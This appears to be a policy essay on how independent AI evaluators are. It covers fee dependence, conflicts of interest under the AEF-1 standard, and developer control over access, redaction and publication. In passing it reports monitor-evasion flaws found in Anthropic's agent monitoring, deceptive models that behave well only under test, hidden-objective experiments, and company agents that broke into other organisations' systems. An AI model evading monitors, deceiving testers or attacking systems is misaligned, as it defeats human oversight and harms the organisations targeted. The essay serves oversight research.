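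Large consultancies don't have this problem. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in their partnership over five years. Even if all of that went to Accenture as fees, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. A strict cap could therefore push work from specialists to big firms, which may know less about AI and have other business with the same developers.

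Capping the share of income from each client also fails to protect an evaluator when several clients object to the same thing. If four developers each supply 15% of its income and all dislike the same strict method, the evaluator could lose 60% of its income by adopting that method, even though it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap, or that evaluators could take on clients outside frontier AI. Both ideas are reasonable for now. A higher cap should at least count free computing power and other help from developers as income, since an evaluator can depend on those as much as on a fee. Giving new evaluators a few years to comply would also be sensible, because almost any new firm gets most of its income from its first client.

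## Which personal and financial ties should disqualify an evaluator

An evaluator could meet any cap on fees, or take no money, and still assign the testing to someone who used to work for the developer, owns its shares or hopes to get a job there. Rules can bar people with such a tie from the work, or allow them to do it if readers are told about the tie.

Disclosing a conflict of interest protects readers less than one might expect. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. The advisers who earned more if the guess was too high inflated their advice more when they had to disclose that incentive, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from testing frontier AI, but the result is a reason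 to bar the most serious conflicts instead of just disclosing them.

### What AEF-1 bars and what evaluators must disclose

Transluce dates AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, to 4 December 2025. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in for each report.

An evaluation meets Clause 2.2 if "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the developer of the model being tested, so it can't own the evaluator or secretly run it.

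The rules on payment are looser. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it never takes money that depends on its results but sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of a test. It discloses in its public reports whether it received any funding.

Clause 2.4 covers equity and employment, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. One checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Because the clause is about disclosure, an evaluator could apparently answer yes, explain the situation and still comply.

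American rules for financial auditors are much stricter on both points. An audit firm is not independent if anyone on the audit team, or that person's spouse, owns a single share in the client.

| Tie | AEF-1 | American financial auditors |
|---|---|---|
| The company controls the evaluator | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Pay depends on the findings | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Staff own shares in the company | Disclose | Not allowed for the audit team, their spouses or dependants |
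| Staff currently work for the company | Disclose | Not allowed |
| Staff recently worked for the company | No specific question | They can't audit any period when they worked there |
| Staff are discussing a job with the company | No specific question | They must report the talks and leave the audit while the talks last |
| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | Disclose | State laws generally require accountants to own most of the firm |

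Some evaluators go further than AEF-1. Apollo Research takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test, and it refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic, an AI developer, wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which is stricter than AEF-1's rule on shares. The Forum could probably turn its disclosure rule on shares into a ban without much opposition from these organisations.

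### Recent jobs and pending offers

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 28 November, argues that the Forum's twelve members have too many ties to the AI industry to count as independent. Some people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second post, about the standard's loopholes.

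The employment question covers only the present. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who has just left the developer could truthfully answer no. So could someone who has finished a consulting contract with the company or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

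He gives two examples of past work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. OpenAI was one of the companies METR evaluated for the report, but Cunningham's old job doesn't appear in its AEF-1 checklist. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the safety report for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

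There is no evidence that either man softened a finding. But Hewitt's case involves a problem that auditors call self-review, in which people judge something they helped to produce. Someone who advised on a model's safety might be slow to notice a danger that their advice missed. This can happen even if they have no money at stake and no friends at the company.

A journal's look-back period wouldn't have stopped either of them from taking part, since PNAS asks authors to declare such interests but doesn't ban them from publishing. The comparison therefore supports adding a question about past work to the checklist, which would take almost no effort. Excluding people for past work would need a stronger argument.

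In the third case, according to Bak-Coleman, a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's pace of AI research this autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, and it disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. A less scrupulous evaluator could have left out the talks and cited the checklist as evidence that it had no conflicts, although that would arguably have broken the general duty to disclose them.

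METR disclosed the person's job talks, but the rules for American accountants would have required removing that person from the work until the talks ended. California's AB 1405 will similarly forbid job negotiations during the AI audits it covers.

A pending job offer can matter more than shares. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and owns $1 million of a developer's stock. A harsh report that cut the company's value by 2% would cost the evaluator $20,000. Now suppose the developer has offered the evaluator a job at $800,000. If the same report raised the chance of losing the offer by 10 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator an expected $60,000 in the first year alone. AEF-1 has a specific question about shares but none about pending job offers.

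### Investments by a competitor

Clause 2.2 covers control by the developer under test, but not by its rivals. As Bak-Coleman notes, OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic without breaking this clause. Another part of the standard would require the evaluator to disclose any stake OpenAI held.

A rival's influence would probably make a report too harsh, which would be unfair to the company being tested and would give every developer a good excuse to dismiss bad results. The company might also refuse to share its secrets if it thought a competitor could learn them through the evaluator.

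SecureBio has a better rule, since it doesn't let any AI developer control its research or assessments. The Forum could extend clause 2.2 to every AI developer by replacing "the system provider" with "any AI developer".

A small investment in an evaluator is different from control over it. Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November as one of its embedded assessors, had raised money from Anthropic and other investors in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, but clause 2.2 wouldn't stop Goodfire from working for OpenAI.

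Medical groups sometimes limit the role of an expert with a conflict of interest instead of excluding them. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to a drug maker as relevant if its product competes with one that their guidelines discuss. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, Goodfire could help OpenAI's researchers study what happens inside a model while someone else judges whether the model is safe enough to release. Goodfire already seems to be doing something fairly close to this.

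### Family, friends and shared offices

To show how many conflicts the checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman invents a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the new organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this. AEF-1 mentions direct equity held by a spouse or equivalent partner, but in this example a sister holds the shares.

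The general wording of clause 2.4 would still require the man to disclose these ties, but he would have to recognise them as conflicts and be honest about them. Specific questions help because people are bad at judging their own conflicts and find it harder to lie in answer to a direct question than to leave something out.

American audit rules treat relatives differently depending on how close they are and what they do. Investments by spouses and dependants are treated almost as if they were the auditor's own. For parents, siblings and adult children, the main concern is whether they hold an important accounting job at the client. An AI standard could likewise remove an evaluator from a test if a sibling ran the developer's safety team, but not if the sibling worked for the developer in catering.

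Friendships are harder to write rules for. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts staff from some AI developers. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

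That comparison is sound for partners and housemates. American regulators have also punished auditors for friendships. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two cases, one over an audit partner who had grown too close to a client's finance chief and the other over an audit partner's romance with a client's chief accounting officer. But in the first case the auditor had spent heavily on travel and entertainment with his friend, which is very different from sharing a kitchen with people from Anthropic. METR's disclosure describes ties across its staff, so a reader can't tell whether anyone assessing Anthropic had a close friend there whose work was under review. It would help if METR disclosed this for each report.

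Ties among evaluators also matter if one evaluator is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Both organisations are now embedded assessors at OpenAI. Their shared tie is a reason to be a little more cautious about counting their agreement as two separate opinions, though it doesn't compromise either one's view of OpenAI.

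### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Bak-Coleman's broadest complaint is that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the organisations evaluating those companies, while staff move between all three. He compares this to oil companies' investors funding a charity that paid for environmental inspectors. He adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

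METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free computing from them. It doesn't allow an Anthropic engineer to donate, but it apparently accepts money from people who invested in Anthropic, even though an investor may have far more at stake. Its named donors include Schmidt Sciences, a foundation co-founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it.

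An older example involves both a financial and a family tie. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Today METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy as a donor.

These ties are weaker than a developer's fee. METR has many donors and could survive losing most of them. The donors don't choose which model it tests, and some give because they are afraid of AI. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for years, so it would be odd for him to fund METR in the hope that it would miss those dangers. Bak-Coleman expects replies like this, including that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. He answers that the public has to judge the structure from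 outside, so individual intentions aren't the point.

He is right about appearances, but barring every donor with a stake in AI could do more harm than good. People who became rich in technology provide much of the money for AI safety, and many of them own AI shares, if only through large technology companies. Without their money, evaluators would have to rely more on developers' fees, which create a more direct conflict of interest. Disclosure seems a better remedy. An evaluator could publish the known AI holdings of any donor who supplies, say, more than 5% of its income, and refuse money that comes with a say in its research.

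### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consultancy, raises the question of what else an evaluator sells. In December 2025, nine months before announcing this arrangement, the two companies launched a partnership to help large businesses adopt Anthropic's model Claude. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use it. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues were helping clients install.

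The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule this out only if the partnership counts as "significant" business, which the letter doesn't define. A $50 million partnership would be enormous for Apollo Research but negligible for Accenture, though it might be most of the job for the Accenture employees who run it.

Financial auditing again has stricter rules. An American audit firm generally can't have a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except as an ordinary customer. The rules also bar the firm from selling that company many kinds of consulting. Congress tightened these limits after the Enron scandal. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

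Accenture could separate its evaluators from its Claude business by giving them different managers and paying them bonuses that don't depend on Claude's sales. That would reduce the pressure on individual evaluators, but the same chief executive would still run both. Anthropic now describes Accenture as one of its evaluators alongside METR and SecureBio, but Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's success that the other two don't appear to share.

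### How many experts a strict rule would leave

The best argument against strict rules is that few people can do this work. METR lists 25 people as technical staff. Its team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the person in job talks worked on the assessment full-time, removing them would have cut the team's capacity by about 40%. A replacement brought in halfway through would also have needed access to Anthropic's secrets and several weeks to learn how its systems work.

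AI developers pay their employees partly in shares, and former employees of a private company often can't sell those shares when they want to. They may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale or list on the stock market. A rule requiring evaluators to sell their shares would exclude these people even if they were willing to comply.

A broader ban would disqualify more of the people who are able to do the work. Suppose 100 people in the world could lead a serious test for deception, and 60 of them worked at one of four frontier developers in the past four years, 15 at each. A rule against anyone with a recent job at any developer would leave 40 people. A rule that stopped people from testing only their own former employer would leave 85 for each company. The narrower rule would still remove the most obvious conflict, but it would need a separate condition on shares in a rival, because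 it would let a former OpenAI researcher test Anthropic.

The argument from scarcity is also weaker for some ties than for others. Discussing a job with the company under test makes almost nobody a better evaluator, so excluding people who are doing so loses their labour but no special insight. The argument is stronger for past employment, which is often where evaluators gained their expertise. Shares fall in between, because people with the right skill tend to own them even though owning them adds nothing to that skill.

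### Cooling-off periods, stricter rules for leaders, and public registers

A cooling-off period bars people for a set time rather than permanently. It can apply before an evaluation, so that someone who left OpenAI in March couldn't test its models until the following March. It can also apply afterwards, to stop an evaluator from hinting at leniency in exchange for a job. Uuk proposes this second kind for the European Commission's experts, who would be barred from joining a developer for 12 months.

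A ban on later working for developers is hard on evaluators, who usually earn less than developers' staff and would have fewer places to go next. American accounting law puts more of the burden on the organisations. If someone on the audit team leaves to become, for example, the client's finance chief, their old firm can't audit that company for about a year. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic could still hire a senior METR evaluator into its leadership, but METR then couldn't evaluate Anthropic for a while. This would give Anthropic a reason to delay the hire, and the evaluator wouldn't break any rule by taking the job.

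Another compromise is to apply the strictest rules to whoever decides what the report concludes. The American heart associations have long required the chair of a guideline committee, and most of its members, to have no relevant ties to industry. An AI evaluator could require that the project lead and the people who write the conclusions have not recently worked for the developer, own no shares in it and have no pending job offer from it. A former employee could still explain how the developer's training system works, or run an experiment and have a colleague check the results. The evaluator would keep most of the former employee's expertise, though whoever runs an experiment also makes small decisions that can affect the conclusion.

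A public register would make ties easier to find. Bak-Coleman had to assemble his own map of the links between evaluators, donors and companies. In the United States, drug and device makers must report most of their payments to doctors for a public database. AI developers could likewise report which evaluators they had paid, employed or given shares in recent years. Disclosure would then depend less on evaluators' memory and honesty, and journalists could compare the register with each report, although it would rarely include friendships or discussions about future jobs.

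The European Commission is planning a system to score evaluators on skill and independence. It could treat a consulting job from three years ago as a small problem and a current contract as a large one. But if officials added the two scores together, great skill could make up for a serious conflict of interest. They could prevent this by setting a minimum score for independence.

### METR's "reasonable person" test

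No list can cover every tie, so METR's conflict of interest policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, also includes a general test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all of this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it tries to reduce conflicts where possible and discloses any remaining ones in its reports.

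This test catches ties that AEF-1's checklist misses, including job discussions, close friendships and a sibling's shares. It also considers what each person did. Most readers would probably trust the assessment about as much as before if the METR employee who was talking to Anthropic about a job had only cleaned up data, but many would trust it less if that employee had decided how to describe the main finding.

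American financial auditing has a similar general test, based on what a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude. But it has fixed bans too, and a regulator can overrule an auditor's opinion of its own independence. At METR, insiders judge what a reasonable outsider would think. They know their colleagues, probably like them, and may find it hard to imagine a stranger's suspicion. Bak-Coleman applied the same test to the Forum's members as a group, and he clearly thinks many reasonable people would trust them less.

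METR could ask outsiders how they view a conflict of interest instead of imagining their reactions. Before an assessment starts, it could show an anonymised description of each conflict to a few people with no connection to AI companies or their donors, and remove the team member concerned if most of them said they would trust the result less. This would be cheap and wouldn't require METR to reveal anything about the developer's models.

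## Who controls access, redaction and publication

An evaluator with no ties to a developer still needs that developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and usually has to show the developer its report before publication. The developer can use these terms to influence the report a great deal without editing the text.

### How the terms of a test shape its findings

Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators with only a few days mostly have to run tests they already have, because it takes longer to design a new test or find out why an old one gave a strange result. Their report can be entirely accurate and still miss what they would have found with another two weeks.

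A cap on how often evaluators may query the model makes rare misbehavior harder to detect. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, an evaluator who watches 300 independent tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So after 300 tasks without misbehavior, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but can't say much about a rate of 0.1%. In a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day, 0.1% would mean 1,000 incidents daily. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 clean tasks, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

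The developer also has a large say in what the evaluator investigates. The first phase of METR's alignment work at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. If a worrying behavior began in a different run, METR could miss it even if its work were excellent.

Confidentiality terms affect what employees tell evaluators. Apollo Research can talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reports. An engineer worried about a model might well say nothing for fear of losing their job.

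A developer that expects lawsuits may also prefer that evaluators write less down, because a court could order it to hand over their reports. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, point out that a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

### Three levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a few days with a chatbot to a copy of the model's weights. The January paper by Charnock and colleagues proposes three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to make the word more precise. These access levels describe what the developer gives an evaluator, whereas the AI Assurance Levels discussed earlier rate a whole audit.

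| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its chain of thought; minimal information about how the developer made and tested it | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | These tests found no obvious danger; the model may have abilities that they failed to draw out |
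| AL2, grey-box | Some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each word; substantial information about training, safeguards and internal tests | A large jump in ability | Targeted tests found no danger, and evaluators know more about where to look |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it; comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | A hidden ability is much less likely, though still possible |

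The first two levels differ partly in how well an evaluator can detect rare answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read its answers has about a 5% chance of seeing it in 500 queries. An evaluator who can also see the probability of each word can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for the model to produce it, but this works only for answers the evaluator has thought of.

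White-box access matters most if the model might be deceptive. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a deceptive model that can detect tests could appear harmless in them and behave differently afterwards, so outside evaluators need to look inside it. An experiment Anthropic published in March 2025 supports this. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, but few other experiments have compared levels of access so directly.

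Most outside tests of unreleased models are still black-box. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would count as black-box even though METR saw the raw chain of thought and a version without the usual guardrails.

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think these descriptions correspond to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, though this is their reading rather than the Commission's. If they are right, a developer could offer black-box access to a much more capable model and call it best practice. The levels would be more useful if the AI Office said which one it expects for each kind of model.

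Even AL3 covers only the model and information about it. Someone has to go inside the company to find out whether its staff read the alerts from their monitoring system and whether the monitors cover every agent.

### The embedded assessments so far

All of the assessments in the table took place, or are taking place, at Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Host | Evaluators and time | What they can examine | Main limits |
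|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | METR: one person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors and secures Anthropic's own AI agents | Small scale; the full report stayed private |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research: six days on site | Records of what OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face | No queries to the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data |
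| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR: about two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Data on models, computing power and staffing; about 15 interviews | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models; heavy redaction |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo Research: six people, four months | Evidence on whether models try to subvert their developer | Free conversation only with approved employees |
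| OpenAI, from November 2026 | METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Nothing outside that run in the first phase |
| OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce: six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models | No publishing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

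These evaluations have quickly grown in scale. METR's first visit to Anthropic took one person three weeks. Its second took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo Research's pilot will take roughly 100 if all six people work on it full-time.

That first visit produced the most detailed public results. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the employee, David Rein, substantial access and made staff available to answer his questions. Rein found several ways in which an agent could escape monitoring or fool the monitors. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours. He suspected that at least 5 to 20 basic flaws existed, but expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks. None of his findings seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

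Rein also tested whether the models could exploit such weaknesses, and they were bad at it. He showed them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked them to tell which were good. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12. Much of Rein's confidence in the monitoring therefore depended on the models' lack of knowledge about how it worked. An outsider who could only query the model would have struggled to discover this, and it may not hold for the next model.

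Publication took longer than the fix. METR announced the exercise in March but published Rein's detailed findings only in May, in its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic got the full 26 pages, and some of Rein's METR colleagues got a redacted version. This limited what the public could see and made it harder for others at METR to catch a mistake in his work.

The investigation at OpenAI had more serious gaps. METR and Redwood Research wanted to understand why OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, but they couldn't question the model that did it. They had to ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts after noticing limitations in the first. Because there was so much material, they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The visit lasted six days, which is very little for an incident of this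 size, but without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

Three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reported this summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz makes the point in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

METR and Redwood Research have since gone back to OpenAI. In October METR reported that one employee from each organisation had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another such test. The four assessments that OpenAI announced in November haven't produced results yet. Mowshowitz writes that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of those assessments unacceptable.

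### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report are the best evidence so far on whether an evaluator can contradict a developer while working under the developer's terms. The report concluded that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a private version with more detail than the public one.

On 20 October METR reviewed the section on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

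The next disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been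 more informative than "less than two".

Although 1.97 is less than 2, a reader of the public report would probably have imagined a comfortable margin. Only someone with the private version could know that the margin was small. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have influenced the timing, but nobody has shown that it did.

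Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November posts, so it presumably allowed these embarrassing details to appear. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vaguely framed questions. These reviews are good evidence that METR reached its own conclusions and could publish them.

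### What Anthropic removed, and how readers found out

Readers couldn't check METR's reasoning. METR's longer assessment of Anthropic's research, published on the same day in November, does give a benchmark estimate with its uncertainty. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits.

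Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for assessing risk. METR says this in a summary at the top of its post, and a table further down lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR admits that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what was removed.

Disclosing the redactions is unusually open, and much better than leaving things out silently. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Other experts could have helped with this. If ten outsiders had read the evidence and eight had disagreed with METR, the public would have learned something important. Because the evidence is redacted, readers have to trust the judgement of a small team.

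Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could help other developers go faster, is reasonable. The assessment was about how a leading company uses AI to do research, which its competitors would like to know. Someone who thinks AI development is already too fast should probably want some of this kept secret. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any evidence about a company's research, and only people inside the arrangement can judge whether Anthropic applied it too broadly.

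Another arrangement lets the evaluator comment on cuts to the developer's own report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and told readers what it thought of the removals. This is a small burden on the developer, and readers at least learn whether someone outside the company found the missing passages important.

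### What an open fight over publication looks like

None of the evaluators in these cases appears to have accused a developer of suppressing a finding because it was unfavourable. That may be because it hasn't happened, or because evaluators who signed confidentiality agreements can't say so or would rather settle disputes privately.

Medicine has had public disputes over sponsors' control of publication. In the late 1980s a drug company paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper rivals. She found that the drugs worked equally well. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. In 1995 she withdrew the paper under threat of a lawsuit, when a leading medical journal was about to print it. It appeared in 1997, after newspapers had reported the dispute.

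OpenAI's 2025 contract terms gave it a similar veto. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used it as Synthroid's maker did, and its newer terms with Apollo Research are narrower. But even an unused veto can affect a report, because an evaluator who knows about it may leave out passages the company might block.

In 2001, the editors of about a dozen leading medical journals announced that they would refuse studies whose sponsors could withhold publication. Because researchers needed to publish in those journals, the policy gave them a strong argument in negotiations with drug companies. No journal has comparable influence over AI evaluations. Regulators, insurers and large customers could apply similar pressure by giving no weight to any outside test that the developer could have blocked.

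Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could ease developers' worries about legal risk by including an exit clause, which would let the developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This would make things worse, because a developer could start four assessments, cancel the one that was going badly and advertise the other three. If developers insist on exit clauses, they should at least have to announce every assessment when it begins, so that cancellations are visible.

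### The hope of being invited back

An evaluator that loses access to one frontier developer's models can't easily replace that developer with another, because only a few such companies exist. An organisation that specialises in testing unreleased models depends on them for most of its work.

METR's history with Anthropic is encouraging because it shows that criticism doesn't automatically end the relationship. METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in March and called the company's risk analysis inadequate in May, but Anthropic still gave it eleven weeks of inside access starting in August. OpenAI also brought METR back after the Hugging Face investigation.

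But these are the evaluators that developers invited back. If a developer had stopped answering emails from a harsher organisation, outsiders probably wouldn't know. METR is also hard to drop, because it is famous and journalists would ask why it had gone. A new group of five people doesn't have that protection, and may reasonably decide to soften its criticism until it is better known.

Evaluators can also be careful in milder ways than changing a conclusion. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies in its Frontier Risk Report, although many readers would have liked to know which company had the worst monitoring. Such a choice suits the developers even when the evaluator makes it openly and in good faith.

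### Is access evidence?

Evaluators need more than access, as Brookings points out in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A person can spend a month inside a company, read everything and talk to everyone, and still leave with a favourable impression that proves very little.

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose that before the assessment there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly working against its developer, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would catch such a model only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 18%. Two evaluators with identical access could differ this much in their ability to detect subversion, and both could truthfully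 write that they found no evidence of it.

For its October review, METR had a private report, extra documents and a good relationship with Anthropic, but it still wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR deserves credit for admitting this, since many readers would otherwise have taken its agreement with Anthropic as stronger confirmation than it was.

A developer, or preferably a third party, should test how well evaluators find problems by planting some, such as a model trained to misbehave in a particular way or a false entry in the monitoring records. The evaluators would know that there might be something to find, but not what. If they missed most of the planted problems, readers would know to put less trust in a report that found nothing wrong. Rein tested Anthropic's monitors in a similar way, by attacking them and seeing what they caught.

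Access still matters. In the experiment with the hidden objective, the team without the weights and training data started with a worse chance of finding it. Access limits what evaluators can find, and their methods and time determine how close they get to that limit. A developer that advertises "employee-like access" hasn't told the public whether evaluators had the methods and time to use it well.

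### Terms that would make evaluators harder to pressure

Charnock and colleagues propose giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Specifying the role is useful because a company could otherwise truthfully claim to give evaluators employee-level access while giving them only the access its payroll staff have. Transluce has a good way to handle limits on access until such terms are standard. Its report will list what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

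US nuclear regulations require power plants to give the government's resident inspectors immediate, unfettered access equivalent to a regular employee's. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Evaluators at AI companies have no comparable rights. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits among the options for timing, but an evaluator who needs the company's approval and a company laptop can't arrive unannounced.

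The evaluators would keep editorial control over publication, and the developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would then tell readers whether their conclusions depend on the redacted information. Apollo Research treats its right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI as an essential part of the agreement. This disclosure would be even more useful if evaluators also said whether the redacted evidence made them more or less worried, which would reveal very little about a company's technology.

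The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter adds a time limit on withholding material. This suits AI because a technique that saves a company months of work today may be common knowledge in a year. Delays that give a developer time to fix a weakness could be shorter, since Anthropic fixed one flaw in a day, though other flaws took longer. When the time ran out, the evaluator could publish the withheld material unless the developer gave a new reason to keep it secret.

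Someone also has to decide whether a redaction is legitimate. Transluce can take a dispute over one as far as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which is more independent than the team whose work is under review but still part of OpenAI. The two sides could instead name an outside arbitrator before the work starts and give that person ten days to rule on each dispute.

Serious safety concerns need a similar route. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or an equivalent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and particularly serious ones to a government if everything else failed. The contract or the law needs to allow that last step. Otherwise an evaluator who found something alarming might have to break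 a promise of confidentiality to warn the authorities.

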